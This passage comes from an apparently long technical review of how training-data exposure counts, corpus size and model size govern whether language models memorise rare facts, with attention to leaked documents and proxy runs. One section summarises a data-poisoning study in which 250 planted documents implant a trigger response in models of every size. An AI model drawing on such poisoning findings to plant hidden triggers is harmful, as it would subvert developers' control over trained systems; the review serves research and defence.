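Part of the baseline reflects general language skill rather than memory, which weakens this evidence that large models retain a single exposure better. Any model trained on Wikipedia will predict many words of an unseen Wikipedia article correctly, and a larger model will usually predict more. Tirumala and colleagues do not subtract the accuracy that each model would have had without the extra batch, so their baseline cannot separate retention from general skill. They also found that, in a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the loss on the batch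 kept rising after accuracy had levelled off, which means the model was still becoming less confident in the right words. Experiments with planted facts measure forgetting better because a model cannot guess those facts from general knowledge.

### What a small model's failure predicts

In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tested whether developers can use a small model to predict which passages a large one will memorise. They used the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same text in the same order. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model produced the next 32 exactly. They then used the sequences each smaller model had memorised to predict which ones the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, would memorise.

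A small model's *precision* as a predictor is the share of the passages it memorised that the 12-billion-parameter model also memorised. Its *recall* is the share of the large model's memorised passages that the small model also memorised. The last column below gives the chance that the large model memorised a passage when the small model did not, calculated from precision, recall and the large model's overall memorisation rate of 1.62%.

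| Smaller model | Precision | Recall | Chance that the large model memorised a passage the small one missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 95.6% | 19.7% | 1.31% |
| 410 million | 94.0% | 40.1% | 0.98% |
| 1.4 billion | 92.6% | 55.4% | 0.73% |
| 2.8 billion | 90.9% | 65.8% | 0.56% |
| 6.9 billion | 88.4% | 79.5% | 0.34% |

If a small model has memorised a passage, the large one almost certainly has as well. But a small model's failure to memorise a passage is very weak evidence that the large one has also failed. The chance that the large model memorised a randomly chosen passage is 1.62%, and it falls only to 1.31% if the smallest model did not memorise it. Even the model with 1.4 billion parameters failed to memorise nearly half of what the large model memorised. Biderman and colleagues note that developers typically use small models to predict the behaviour of models ten to a hundred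 times larger, which is a bigger gap than the one between these two models.

Missing a passage is also worse than raising a false alarm. Suppose a developer is worried about 1,000 passages, all of which the 12-billion-parameter model would memorise. At the average rate, the smallest model would reproduce about 197 of them, and the developer would get no warning about the other 803. A false alarm wastes a cheap training run and perhaps leads to some unnecessary filtering. When a passage is missed, the developer pays for the full run and ends up with a model that contains the text. A proxy run for a filter is meant to show that the large model will *not* learn something, and a small model with low recall can't show this.

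These results also show that the largest model needed fewer exposures, at least for recitation. Every Pythia model saw each passage equally often, so a passage that only the largest memorised must have appeared often enough for that model but not for the smaller ones. This inference rests on individual passages rather than average scores, but it doesn't show how many exposures each model needed. However, about 4% of the passages that the smallest model memorised were not extractable from the largest.

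Biderman and colleagues repeated the comparison on models trained on data with fewer duplicates, and the smallest model's recall was about the same, at 21.8%. When they required 64 matching tokens instead of 32, its recall fell to 14.0%.

Testing the large model itself partway through training was not much better. The 12-billion-parameter model had memorised only half of the early passages it would reproduce at the end after about 16% of its training. Its recall passed 90% only after 86% of training. An earlier draft reported much higher recall for these checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code. Biderman and colleagues suggest putting sensitive passages early in the training order, so that a short test run at least includes them.

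A less strict test may reveal more about memorisation in a small model. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compared models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters and found that the smaller one reproduced text exactly too rarely for a stable comparison. The researchers instead measured partial overlap with the original text. The smaller model still scored lower on this measure, but above the minimum.

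### Books in open-weight models

More recent work tests much larger models on text that varies enormously in popularity. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that was in several of the models' training data. They calculated the probability that a model would produce the next 50 tokens of a book exactly if it picked tokens at random according to its own predictions. This is the product of 50 probabilities, so even a model that gives each correct token a 90% probability has only a 0.5% chance of getting them all right. They counted anything above 0.1% as extraction. In books published after the models were trained, only copyright notices and popular quotations exceeded this threshold.

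They ran this test at every tenth character of each book and added up how much of the text it covered. The figures below use a stricter cut-off of 1%. The novel *Sandman Slim* is much less famous than *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | *Harry Potter* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

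The two Llama models are about the same size and come from the same company, so the large gap on *Harry Potter* must come mostly from differences in training. On *Sandman Slim*, the largest model had almost no advantage over one about a sixth of its size, and with a cut-off of 50% the smaller model was ahead. Results for most of the 200 books were closer to those for *Sandman Slim*. Larger models do not reliably memorise text verbatim when it is rare in the corpus.

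Size still affected memorisation within a model family. Llama 3.1 70B memorised most of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, while the 8-billion-parameter version memorised much less. When Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it generated an almost perfect copy of the book. Yet the same model reproduced only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, so a low average rate can conceal near-complete memorisation of individual books.

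Exact matching also misses a good deal of memorised text. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) also counted continuations within a few small edits of the original. This raised the share of extractable sequences from 1.42% to 2.57% for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on Wikipedia text. Some passages with no measurable chance of exact reproduction had a chance above 85% of a near match.

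### From reciting a passage to answering a question

The extraction test gives the model the beginning of the document, which a person seeking hazardous information would usually lack. Carlini and colleagues make this point about attackers in general. If a model reproduces a text only after an exact prompt of 100 tokens, probably only someone who already has the document can extract it, and that person has little need of the model.

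A model that can recite a passage may still be unable to answer questions about it, and larger models may memorise faster without making better use of what they memorise. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) found that when Pythia models were trained further on new text, the larger ones memorised it faster but were slower to extend a new property correctly to related categories. That experiment concerns generalisation early in further training and does not test whether a model can answer questions about a passage it can recite.

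The opposite case is more worrying for filtering, because a model may be able to recall a fact without being able to recite any text that states it. Suppose the 12 residual documents about the clock are all worded differently. Models rarely memorise word for word a passage that occurs only once, so an extraction test would probably recover none of them. But the model has still had 12 exposures to the fact, and answering the question takes only one correct word, while the test requires 50 correct tokens in a row. Factual recall could therefore need far fewer exposures than recitation.

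Allowing near matches does not solve this problem. Cooper and colleagues' later work allows up to five edits in some tests, and a continuation in which the clock strikes twelve at noon would pass with one edit while getting the fact wrong. An exact test would reject a continuation that had the right number but lacked a comma. Models may still get the informative words right, since Tirumala and colleagues found that a 355-million-parameter model memorised nouns and numerals sooner than verbs and adjectives. But this tendency across a whole corpus is weak evidence about a particular number in a particular document.

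Deduplication removes copies, and unusual wording helps a document get past a filter, so leaked documents are more likely to resemble the 12 differently worded texts than a single text with 12 copies. A developer who searches for leaks only with extraction tests would therefore tend to miss the facts most likely to have leaked.

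## Facts planted in training data at known counts

The most direct way to measure an exposure threshold is to invent a fact, insert it into the training data a chosen number of times, and test whether the model recalls it. Because the fact is invented, the inserted copies are the model's only exposures to it. Choosing at random which facts get one copy and which get sixteen also evens out the differences in wording that complicate document counts in existing corpora.

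The drawback is that researchers have to do the training themselves, which is expensive. They save money by resuming from a partly trained model, or by planting thousands of texts at different counts in a single run. Even so, the largest model in the experiments below has only 13 billion parameters.

### What one exposure adds

Chang and colleagues resumed training from saved copies, or *checkpoints*, of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, taken after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. OLMo is an open family of models whose training data are public. They added 120 invented passages to the training data, of which 40 appeared once, 40 appeared ten times in the same words, and 40 appeared ten times in different words. Repetitions were 100 updates apart, and each update covered about four million tokens. Ordinary training then continued for another 1,500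 updates.

The log probability of the right answer jumped after each exposure and then fell, but the model usually kept some of the gain until the next exposure. Recall therefore built up through many small increases. The first exposure added the most, and later ones each added roughly the same amount.

The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure to a new fact than the smaller one, even when both trained at the same learning rate. But a model that had trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one that had trained on 170 billion.

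To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated *R*(*t*), the share of the total gain that remains *t* updates after its last peak. It fell along a nearly straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of time:

$$R(t) \approx a\,\log_{10}\frac{\tau}{t}$$

Here *τ* is the time at which the line reaches zero, and *a* is the share of the original gain that the model loses with each tenfold increase in time. For the 7-billion-parameter model at the middle checkpoint, tested with reworded sentences after ten identical exposures, *a* was 0.25 and *τ* was about 95 billion tokens, or 23,000 updates. On this line, the model keeps 59% of the gain after 100 updates, 34% after 1,000 and 9% after 10,000.

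Chang and colleagues describe this as a power law, but a true power law approaches zero without reaching it. If the straight line holds, a model completely forgets a rare fact between exposures more than 95 billion tokens apart, which is the "learnability threshold" they hypothesise. If forgetting levels off instead, even widely spaced exposures could eventually add up. The measurements stop about 1,500 updates after the last exposure, so *τ* lies roughly fifteen times further out than the data.

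The same caution applies to the effect of size on forgetting. At the two later checkpoints, *τ* was 2 to 37 times as long for the larger model, with a median of about 5, across all twelve comparisons that the published tables allow. The smaller model's earliest checkpoint behaved too erratically for a useful comparison. But the slopes for the two sizes were similar, and a small difference in how much a model retains greatly changes *τ*, the projected zero point. The smaller model also normally trains at a higher learning rate, which speeds up forgetting. The evidence that the larger model gains more per exposure is therefore stronger than the evidence that it forgets more slowly.

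When Chang and colleagues cut the batch size, the amount of text in each update, to a sixteenth, *τ* fell from 95 billion tokens to about 3 billion, but only from 23,000 updates to 12,000. The gap between exposures is therefore better measured in updates than in tokens. If a developer uses bigger batches for a bigger model, the number of updates between two leaked documents grows more slowly than the corpus does.

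Identical copies produced larger immediate gains than reworded ones, but those gains faded faster, and the two ended at a similar level. After reworded exposures, the model did almost as well on paraphrased sentences as on the originals. Leaked documents will mostly differ in wording, and this result gives no reason to expect those differences to keep a model from learning the content the documents share.

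These runs measure how fast knowledge builds up and fades, but not an exposure threshold. Chang and colleagues tracked probabilities and did not ask the models to answer questions. Ten exposures within about four billion tokens is a far higher concentration than a dozen leaked documents in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

### How the gap decides whether knowledge accumulates

A made-up example shows how gains and forgetting combine. Suppose a score measures how strongly a model favours "thirteen" when asked about the clock in Tarn Wick. Each exposure adds one point to a small model's score and two to a large model's. Both models lose half their score every 200,000 documents, and each answers correctly once its score reaches three.

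If *g* is the gain per exposure and *r* is the share of the score that survives until the next exposure, the score just after exposure number *n* is

$$S_n = g\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1}) = g\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

However large *n* becomes, the score can never exceed *g*/(1 − *r*). With evenly spaced documents, the scores just after the last exposure are:

| Documents in corpus | Relevant documents | Gap between them | Score kept across the gap | Small model | Large model |
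|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12 | 83,000 | 75% | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| 10 million | 12 | 833,000 | 6% | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 10 million | 40 | 250,000 | 42% | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 10 million | 120 | 83,000 | 75% | 4.0 | 8.0 |

In the small corpus, the small model learns the fact at the fifth exposure. In the larger corpus, neither model learns it from 12 documents. Training for longer with the same gap between exposures would not help, because the models forget almost all of what they learned from one exposure before the next. With 40 documents, only the large model learns the fact.

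The small model can learn the fact if relevant documents are less than about 117,000 documents apart, while the large model can learn it if they are less than about 317,000 apart. Doubling the gain per exposure therefore cuts the share of relevant documents needed by a factor of 2.7. If the large model also forgot more slowly, it would need an even smaller share.

The example probably overstates the effect of dilution. If the score halves at a constant rate, a tenfold longer gap cuts what survives from 75% to 6%. On the line that Chang and colleagues fitted, a tenfold longer gap removes another quarter of the original gain, so a model that would have kept 59% of that gain keeps 34%. Because gains fade more slowly as they age, the effects of widely spaced documents have a better chance of adding up.

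### Hubble: the same texts in two corpora

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted many kinds of text in the same training run, including book passages, invented biographies, chat logs and test questions. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, once with the planted texts and once without. They first removed the few thousand documents in the corpus that matched any planted text, then randomly assigned most of the texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

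The planted copies together made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus. To check that the different kinds of text did not affect one another, Wei and colleagues trained three more models, each with only one kind. Each performed like the main model on the text they shared.

On nearly every test, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less when it trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion, with the same number of copies. What a model learns therefore depends on more than the count. Wei and colleagues go further and attribute memorisation to how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus. Their comparison shows that a fixed count has less effect in a larger corpus, but it does not establish that five times as many copies in five times as much text would have exactly the same effect.

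On the 500-billion-token corpus, the larger model memorised more than the smaller one at every exposure count, and its memorisation became measurable at lower counts. Because both models trained on the same text, this is direct evidence that the larger one needs fewer exposures.

The biographies come closest to long-tail facts. Each gives a fictional person's nationality, birthplace, university and other details. When the prompt supplied most of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens filled in missing details with nearly 100% accuracy after only 16 copies. It did much worse when the prompt gave only the person's name. Someone asking about a leaked fact would usually have similarly little context to supply, so the model would need more copies to answer a plain question than the first result suggests. The model also learned some kinds of detail better than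 others from the same biography, so a model can learn only some of the facts in a leaked document.

Wei and colleagues then replaced the identical copies with paraphrases. At high counts, the 8-billion-parameter model answered name-only questions more accurately after training on paraphrases than on identical copies. Varied wording seems to have helped the model learn the facts in a form it could use more flexibly. But models trained on paraphrases of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, still could not answer the original questions.

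In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a question and its answer raised accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about real people, places and works. Because the answers are true, other documents in the corpus may also state them, and the single copy may have strengthened a fact the model had already partly learned. One copy of an invented fact would probably have less effect.

The threshold also depends on the test. On the same Wikipedia passages, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens had measurably lower loss at four copies, but its rate of exact reproduction did not rise until 16.

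Six more models, each with 1 billion parameters, were trained on 100 billion tokens to test the effect of timing. Each received the planted texts in only one half or one quarter of training. The model that received all the copies in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end of training, while the one that received them all in the last quarter memorised more than a model that received them throughout the run. The number of copies and their share of the corpus were the same in each case.

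Putting sensitive text early in training is therefore a possible defence, as Wei and colleagues suggest. It also fits the proposal by Biderman and colleagues to place such text where a short test run will include it. It is of limited use against leaks, because the developer does not know which documents have leaked. The developer could still put first the documents that a filter scores just below its cut-off.

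### When more data erases a known number of copies

A model that has trained on a benchmark's questions will get an inflated score, which gives developers a practical reason to study planted test questions. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) studied this problem by varying parameters, tokens and repetitions separately. They mixed questions from seven benchmarks, inserted different groups of them into the training data between 4 and 144 times, and held out 10,000 questions. They measured the effect of insertion as the difference in accuracy between the inserted and held-out questions.

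With the corpus fixed at 7 billion tokens, four copies raised accuracy by 5 percentage points for a 124-million-parameter model, 11 points for a 350-million-parameter model, and 20 points for a 1.6-billion-parameter model. The 350-million-parameter model gained 25 points with 12 copies. Interpolating between its results suggests it would need about eight copies to match the largest model's gain from four. On the same text, a model about 4.6 times larger therefore needed roughly half as many copies.

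More training data had the reverse effect. For the 124-million-parameter model, 12 copies added 18 points when it trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, but at 300 tokens per parameter the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

Bordt and colleagues then increased model size and data together, at 20 tokens per parameter. This is the comparison that matters most for a developer who follows compute-optimal training, and it gives the clearest numbers:

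| Parameters | Training tokens (approx.) | Accuracy on questions never inserted | After 4 copies | After 12 copies | After 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 2.5 billion | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 7 billion | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 15.5 billion | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

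Four copies added about 6 points to the smallest model's accuracy and nearly 16 to the largest model's, although the largest model's corpus was 13 times as large. The smallest model needed 12 copies to gain 15 points, so the largest model gained slightly more from a third as many copies at about a fortieth of the concentration. For a real pair of training runs, this supports the claims that larger models learn facts from fewer copies and from a smaller share of the corpus.

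However, going from 774 million to 1.6 billion parameters added nothing to the gain from four copies and slightly reduced the gain from 12. Over that last step, the larger model's advantage and the dilution from its larger corpus roughly cancelled out. At 144 copies, all four models were close to the maximum score, so that column provides little evidence about the effect of model size.

### How long a model remembers

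To see how forgetting produces these results, Bordt and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter model for longer and inserted all the copies between 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens into the run. After another 2.5 billion tokens, all the inserted questions still had an advantage. After 12.5 billion tokens of new text, the accuracy scores no longer showed an advantage, even for questions inserted 144 times.

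This result depended on training with new text. When Bordt and colleagues instead cycled through the same 100 million tokens, forgetting levelled off before the advantage disappeared. They suggest that this explains why earlier work, including that of Tirumala and colleagues, found a stable baseline. A model trained on several passes of a limited corpus may therefore forget less of a leaked fact than one trained on a steady supply of new documents, and each pass also repeats the leaked documents.

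Questions also had a larger advantage when their copies were spread evenly through training than when they clustered near the beginning or the end. This seems to conflict with the *Hubble* result, in which text confined to the last quarter of training was memorised best. However, the two experiments did not test the same schedules, because Bordt and colleagues grouped questions by where their copies happened to fall, while Wei and colleagues deliberately put every copy into one quarter. Leaked documents in a shuffled corpus will usually be spread out, which helped learning in Bordt and colleagues' experiment and did not prevent it in *Hubble*.

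Bordt and colleagues also tested larger OLMo models by inserting questions from four benchmarks into the training data four times. Accuracy in the 7-billion-parameter model rose by 17 points on average. Another 25,000 updates of ordinary training removed 87% of the increase. The 1-billion-parameter model's gain faded along almost the same curve, but over fewer tokens. Stretching that curve by a factor of 5.9, the ratio between the two models' parameter counts, lined it up well with the larger model's curve.

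If this relationship holds in general, the larger model retains what it learned for 5.9 times as many tokens. Under compute-optimal training, its corpus is also 5.9 times larger, so the longer retention would offset the documents' smaller share of the corpus, and both models would remember a fixed number of documents about equally well. The comparison covers only two models, and different learning rates may explain part of the gap. The factor of 5.9 roughly agrees with the median factor of 5 from the forgetting times that Chang and colleagues projected for the same model family.

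One mechanism behind forgetting is *weight decay*, a standard training setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each update. It also shrinks whatever earlier text contributed to the parameters. If *γ* is the learning rate and *λ* the strength of weight decay, the surviving fraction *w* of a contribution made at update *t*₁ is, by update *t*₂,

$$w = \prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2}\left(1-\gamma_i\lambda\right)$$

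With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each update keeps 99.997% of an earlier update's contribution to the weights, so about 5% is left after 100,000 updates. For the 124-million-parameter model, Bordt and colleagues found that the advantage in loss on the inserted questions faded even faster than this calculation implies. They also found that models forget without weight decay, so weight decay cannot be the whole explanation.

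Applying the formula to large training runs, they estimate that the direct contributions from the first 40% of OLMo-7B's training had decayed to nothing by the end, as had those from the first 10% of Llama 3 405B's, assuming a typical setting for weight decay. If 12 leaked documents were spread evenly through each run, about five would fall in the forgotten part of OLMo-7B's training and about one in the forgotten part of Llama 3 405B's. This is a rough guide, because early text also influences how the model learns from everything after it.

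Bordt and colleagues warn against applying their results to unique information such as random strings. In their experiments, the models chose between answers to questions that many of the models could already answer, and the inserted text matched the test text exactly. A model could remember a more arbitrary fact, such as how many times one village clock strikes, for a longer or shorter time than the text in these experiments.

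### Two results that simple dilution does not explain

If simple dilution held, a model would learn less from a fixed number of relevant documents as the corpus grew. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite for rare words. It tested eight model designs, each trained once on a corpus of 10 million words and once on 100 million, with model size fixed at roughly 125 million parameters. The test measures how often a model gives a higher probability to a correct sentence than to one that misuses a rare word, such as one about a boat sleeping on a mat, so guessing scores 50%.

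Models trained on 100 million words did better on the rarest words than models trained on 10 million, even when those words appeared the same number of times in both corpora and so were a tenth as frequent in the larger one. Algayres and colleagues suggest that training on a larger corpus makes a model better at using context. A model can learn more about an unfamiliar word from a sentence if it has already learned the other words in it.

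Two details limit what this implies for facts. The two tests use different words, because a word that occurs once in 10 million words will usually occur more often in 100 million. Most of these models also split rare words into pieces, so a model could work out a word like "overreach" from "over" and "reach" without having learned anything from its single appearance, but it couldn't work out a village clock's number of strokes that way.

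Algayres and colleagues also trained a model that treats every word as one token, so it cannot use familiar word pieces. Its score on the meaning test fell to chance for words that appeared only once in the 100-million-word corpus, but stayed above chance for words that appeared only once in the 10-million-word corpus. Dilution seems to have returned once the model had to learn a word from that single appearance alone.

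The benefit of more context may also end early in training. The earliest OLMo checkpoint had already processed 170 billion tokens, more than a thousand times the size of the larger of these corpora, and Chang and colleagues found no increase in the gain per exposure from that point on. A model probably has to learn a good deal of language before it can learn facts efficiently, but after that, further text mainly gives it more time to forget them.

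The second challenge to dilution comes from research on deliberately planted training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They planted documents to teach each model a simple, easily measured response to a particular phrase. Models of every size learned the response from 250 documents but not from 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, a share about 22 times smaller than for the smallest model.

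The result shows that a tiny percentage of the training data can matter. It supports the claim that larger models learn this behaviour from a smaller share of their training data, since the share needed was almost inversely proportional to the size of the corpus. It does not show that larger models needed fewer documents, because the count stayed about the same. The main runs used only 100, 250 or 500 planted documents, so a moderate decrease would have been hard to detect.

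Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples might offset the additional clean text. In their two smaller models, however, halving or doubling the clean text at a fixed model size also made little difference, so this behaviour may simply be insensitive to dilution over the range they tested. Further training on clean text did weaken a similar learned response in separate runs with a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

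A trigger response is probably easier to learn than a fact and harder to overwrite. All 250 documents teach the same general rule, and any output of the right kind counts as success. To answer the question about Tarn Wick, a model has to store one specific number and connect it with one specific village. An unusual trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else in the corpus, so ordinary text rarely contradicts the rule. But clocks strike twelve at noon in many ordinary documents, and each of those documents pushes the model away from "thirteen". The figure of 250 is therefore not an estimate of how many documents a model needs to learn a fact.

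### Count, share and size

When the corpus grows and the model stays the same size, the planted text's share of the corpus is a better guide to its effect than the number of copies. In both *Hubble* and the experiments with benchmark questions, extra text weakened the effect of a fixed number of copies. When model and corpus grow together in the usual proportion, the number of copies is the better guide. In the results of Bordt and colleagues, a fixed number of copies became more effective up to 774 million parameters and then held roughly steady, while its share of the corpus kept shrinking. The trigger response also depended mainly on the number of copies.

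Forgetting offers a shared explanation, in which learning depends on how many exposures to a fact fall within the stretch of training that the model still retains. Adding text spreads the exposures out, while adding parameters increases the gain from each one and probably lengthens that stretch. Neither the raw count of exposures nor their percentage of the training data captures both effects.

Larger models seem to need moderately fewer exposures to learn a fact. On a fixed corpus, a model 4.6 times larger needed about half as many copies of benchmark questions. When the corpus grew as well, a model 13 times larger needed about a third as many. At that second rate, a model 100 times larger would need about a seventh as many. The exposure threshold did not fall between the two largest models, which is a reason to expect a smaller reduction. No experiment here has measured the threshold for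 an invented fact in a model close to the size of today's largest.

Even a moderate reduction in the number of documents needed to learn a fact can make a proxy run misleading. With 12 leaked documents, a full model that needs 10 would learn the fact, but a proxy that needs 20 would not. The larger corpus would prevent this only if it diluted the leaked documents faster than the larger model's memory improved. That is plausible when a developer trains the full model on far more tokens per parameter than the proxy, as Meta did with Llama 3 70B by using more than ten times the compute-optimal amount of data. These experiments also keep the number of planted documents fixed as the corpus grows, but the number of leaked documents may grow with it.

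## Synthetic experiments and theories of why size helps

The experiments with planted facts show that larger models usually need fewer exposures, but not why. A small model might fail to learn a rare fact because other text uses up its capacity, or because it forgets each exposure before the next one arrives. Researchers test these explanations on invented data, where they control everything there is to learn, and on models simple enough to analyse with equations.

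### How much a model can store

*Knowledge capacity* is the amount of factual information a model can store, often given in bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured it by training models only on invented biographies. A program gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer, and wrote these details in newly assembled sentences each time. Because the details are random, a model cannot infer them and has to store them. Storing one city chosen at random from 200 takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6, bits, and storing all five details of one person takes about 47 bits.

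After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, across many model sizes and versions of the data. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit. The details of a million people take about 47 million bits, so by these ratios a model with 24 million parameters could store them after 1,000 exposures, and a model with 47 million could do so after 100. Doubling the size would therefore cut the exposures needed by 90%. But this applies to a whole collection of facts that nearly fills the model, and even 100 exposures is far more than a long-tail fact gets.

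For storage, the total number of parameters matters more than the number in use at any moment. Many large models are *mixtures of experts*, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a version with 32 experts that used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, and its capacity was only 1.3 times lower than the usual ratio would give. The network's design mattered more for rare facts than for common ones. With 100 exposures, Llama-style models stored 1.3 times less than an updated GPT-2, but with 1,000 exposures the designs were about equal. (Christoph and colleagues found Llama ahead of GPT-2 on Wikipedia, so the ranking may depend on the data and the exact version of each design.)

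Other ways of measuring capacity give different constants. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters and estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter from random data. The models memorised data until they reached capacity. When given more data than they could memorise, they began to learn general patterns and memorised less. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to small networks with random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. In these studies, though, capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

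At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined by Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate. This capacity assumes the model sees every fact about 1,000 times in training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

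### What other text does to capacity

In an ordinary corpus, rare facts compete with everything else for storage. Allen-Zhu and Li imitated this by making seven-eighths of the training tokens "junk", or text without useful knowledge. The figures for mixed text below are calculated from the reported factors by which capacity fell.

| Training text | Exposures to each useful fact | Bits of useful knowledge per parameter |
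|---|---|---|
| Useful facts only | 1,000 | 2 |
| Useful facts only | 100 | 1 |
| One-eighth useful | 1,000 | about 0.8 |
| One-eighth useful | 600 | about 0.7 |
| One-eighth useful | 300 | about 0.3 |
| One-eighth useful | 100 | about 0.05 |
| One-eighth useful, with a source tag | 100 | about 0.5 |

Diluting the training data with junk hurts rarer facts much more than common ones. When the model saw each useful fact 100 times, with or without junk, adding the junk cut its capacity for those facts to a twentieth. At 1,000 exposures, the junk cut capacity to a little less than half.

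Allen-Zhu and Li recovered nearly half of the lost capacity at 100 exposures by putting the same special token at the start of every useful document. The models learned to treat the token as a sign of text rich in facts. A website's address might have the same effect if it appeared with each page. A leaked document from a site full of factual text could then be easier to learn from than one found among scattered forum posts.

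These numbers also imply that lack of space alone doesn't explain why a small model fails on a rare fact. Suppose the clock in Tarn Wick is equally likely to strike any number from 1 to 24 at noon. Storing the right number takes 4.6 bits, and a model with 50 million parameters stores 2.5 million bits even at 0.05 bits per parameter. The model has enough capacity for this fact, but training may use that capacity for other information.

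### Stored but not retrievable

A model can also store a fact yet fail to answer ordinary questions about it. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* (2023), an earlier study with the same kind of biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model could memorise a biography it had seen in only one wording and still fail questions about the person.

Varied wording helps a model recall a fact partly because the model learns to predict each word from everything before it. Suppose every document about the clock reads "Built of red sandstone in 1802 and restored twice, the market clock in Tarn Wick strikes thirteen at noon." The model can learn to produce "thirteen" from the sandstone, the date, the restorations and the village name together. A question that gives only the village name may then not be enough to produce the answer. If the documents give the details in different words and orders,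 the name is the main clue they share, and the model is more likely to connect the number with it.

The *Hubble* experiments with paraphrased biographies point to the same conclusion, so a model may learn a fact in a more usable form from twelve differently worded leaked documents than from twelve copies of one document. Even if a question cannot retrieve the fact, someone who supplies enough of the original passage may still get it.

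### The share at which learning begins

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with educational web pages and varied the *mixing ratio*, the biographies' share of the training tokens. To test recall, they gave the model a person's name and the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and required the exact answer.

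With 320,000 biographies and 32 billion training tokens, models below a certain size learned almost nothing about the people. Above it, accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%. The critical size was larger when the biographies' share was smaller. Varying the share for a model with 70 million parameters produced a similar pattern:

| Biographies' share of tokens | 20% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% |
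|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4% | 0.8% | 7.3% | 27.5% | 40.4% | 58.1% |

Guessing gives 0.4% accuracy. Gu and colleagues call this a *phase transition*, although accuracy climbs steeply over a range of shares rather than jumping at a single point.

Longer training did not help below the critical share. Gu and colleagues kept the share at 20% and extended the run to 512 billion tokens, but the 70-million-parameter model's accuracy stayed near zero even after it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. The biographical details total only about 15 million bits, roughly a tenth of what a model of that size can hold at 2 bits per parameter. In runs that reached a target accuracy, the training needed grew roughly in proportion as the share fell from 80% to 40%, then much faster as it fell further. Therefore, no fixed number of exposures is enough in every corpus.

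The threshold can also be very sharp. Gu and colleagues trained models with 410 million parameters at a 20% share, again on 32 billion tokens, but varied the number of biographies. Accuracy was 40% with 720,000 biographies and 1% with 800,000, although the exposures to each biography fell only from about 89 to about 80. The threshold's exact location is uncertain because Gu and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat all their runs with different random starting points.

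The 70-million-parameter model reached 40% accuracy after about 400 exposures to each biography, while the 410-million-parameter model, trained on the same amount of text, needed about 89. A model about six times larger therefore needed between a fifth and a quarter as many exposures. Both counts are far above the 16 copies that were enough for the 8-billion-parameter *Hubble* model, but that model was much larger, and its prompt included most of the biography.

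### Capacity goes where it lowers the loss most

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by comparing a model to someone packing a knapsack. The model has limited capacity, so it minimizes average loss by storing whatever reduces loss most per bit. A stored bit of a fact reduces loss each time the fact appears, so its value is proportional to the fact's frequency. Each additional bit used for ordinary web text reduces loss by less, because the first bits hold the most useful patterns.

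If *M* is the capacity spent on web text, the loss on that text follows the usual scaling formula, *C* + *A*/*M*^α. Each additional unit of capacity then lowers it by

$$\frac{\alpha A}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

A model stores a fact only when the fact's value is higher than this. The lowest frequency at which storing it pays off is therefore

$$f_{\text{thres}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

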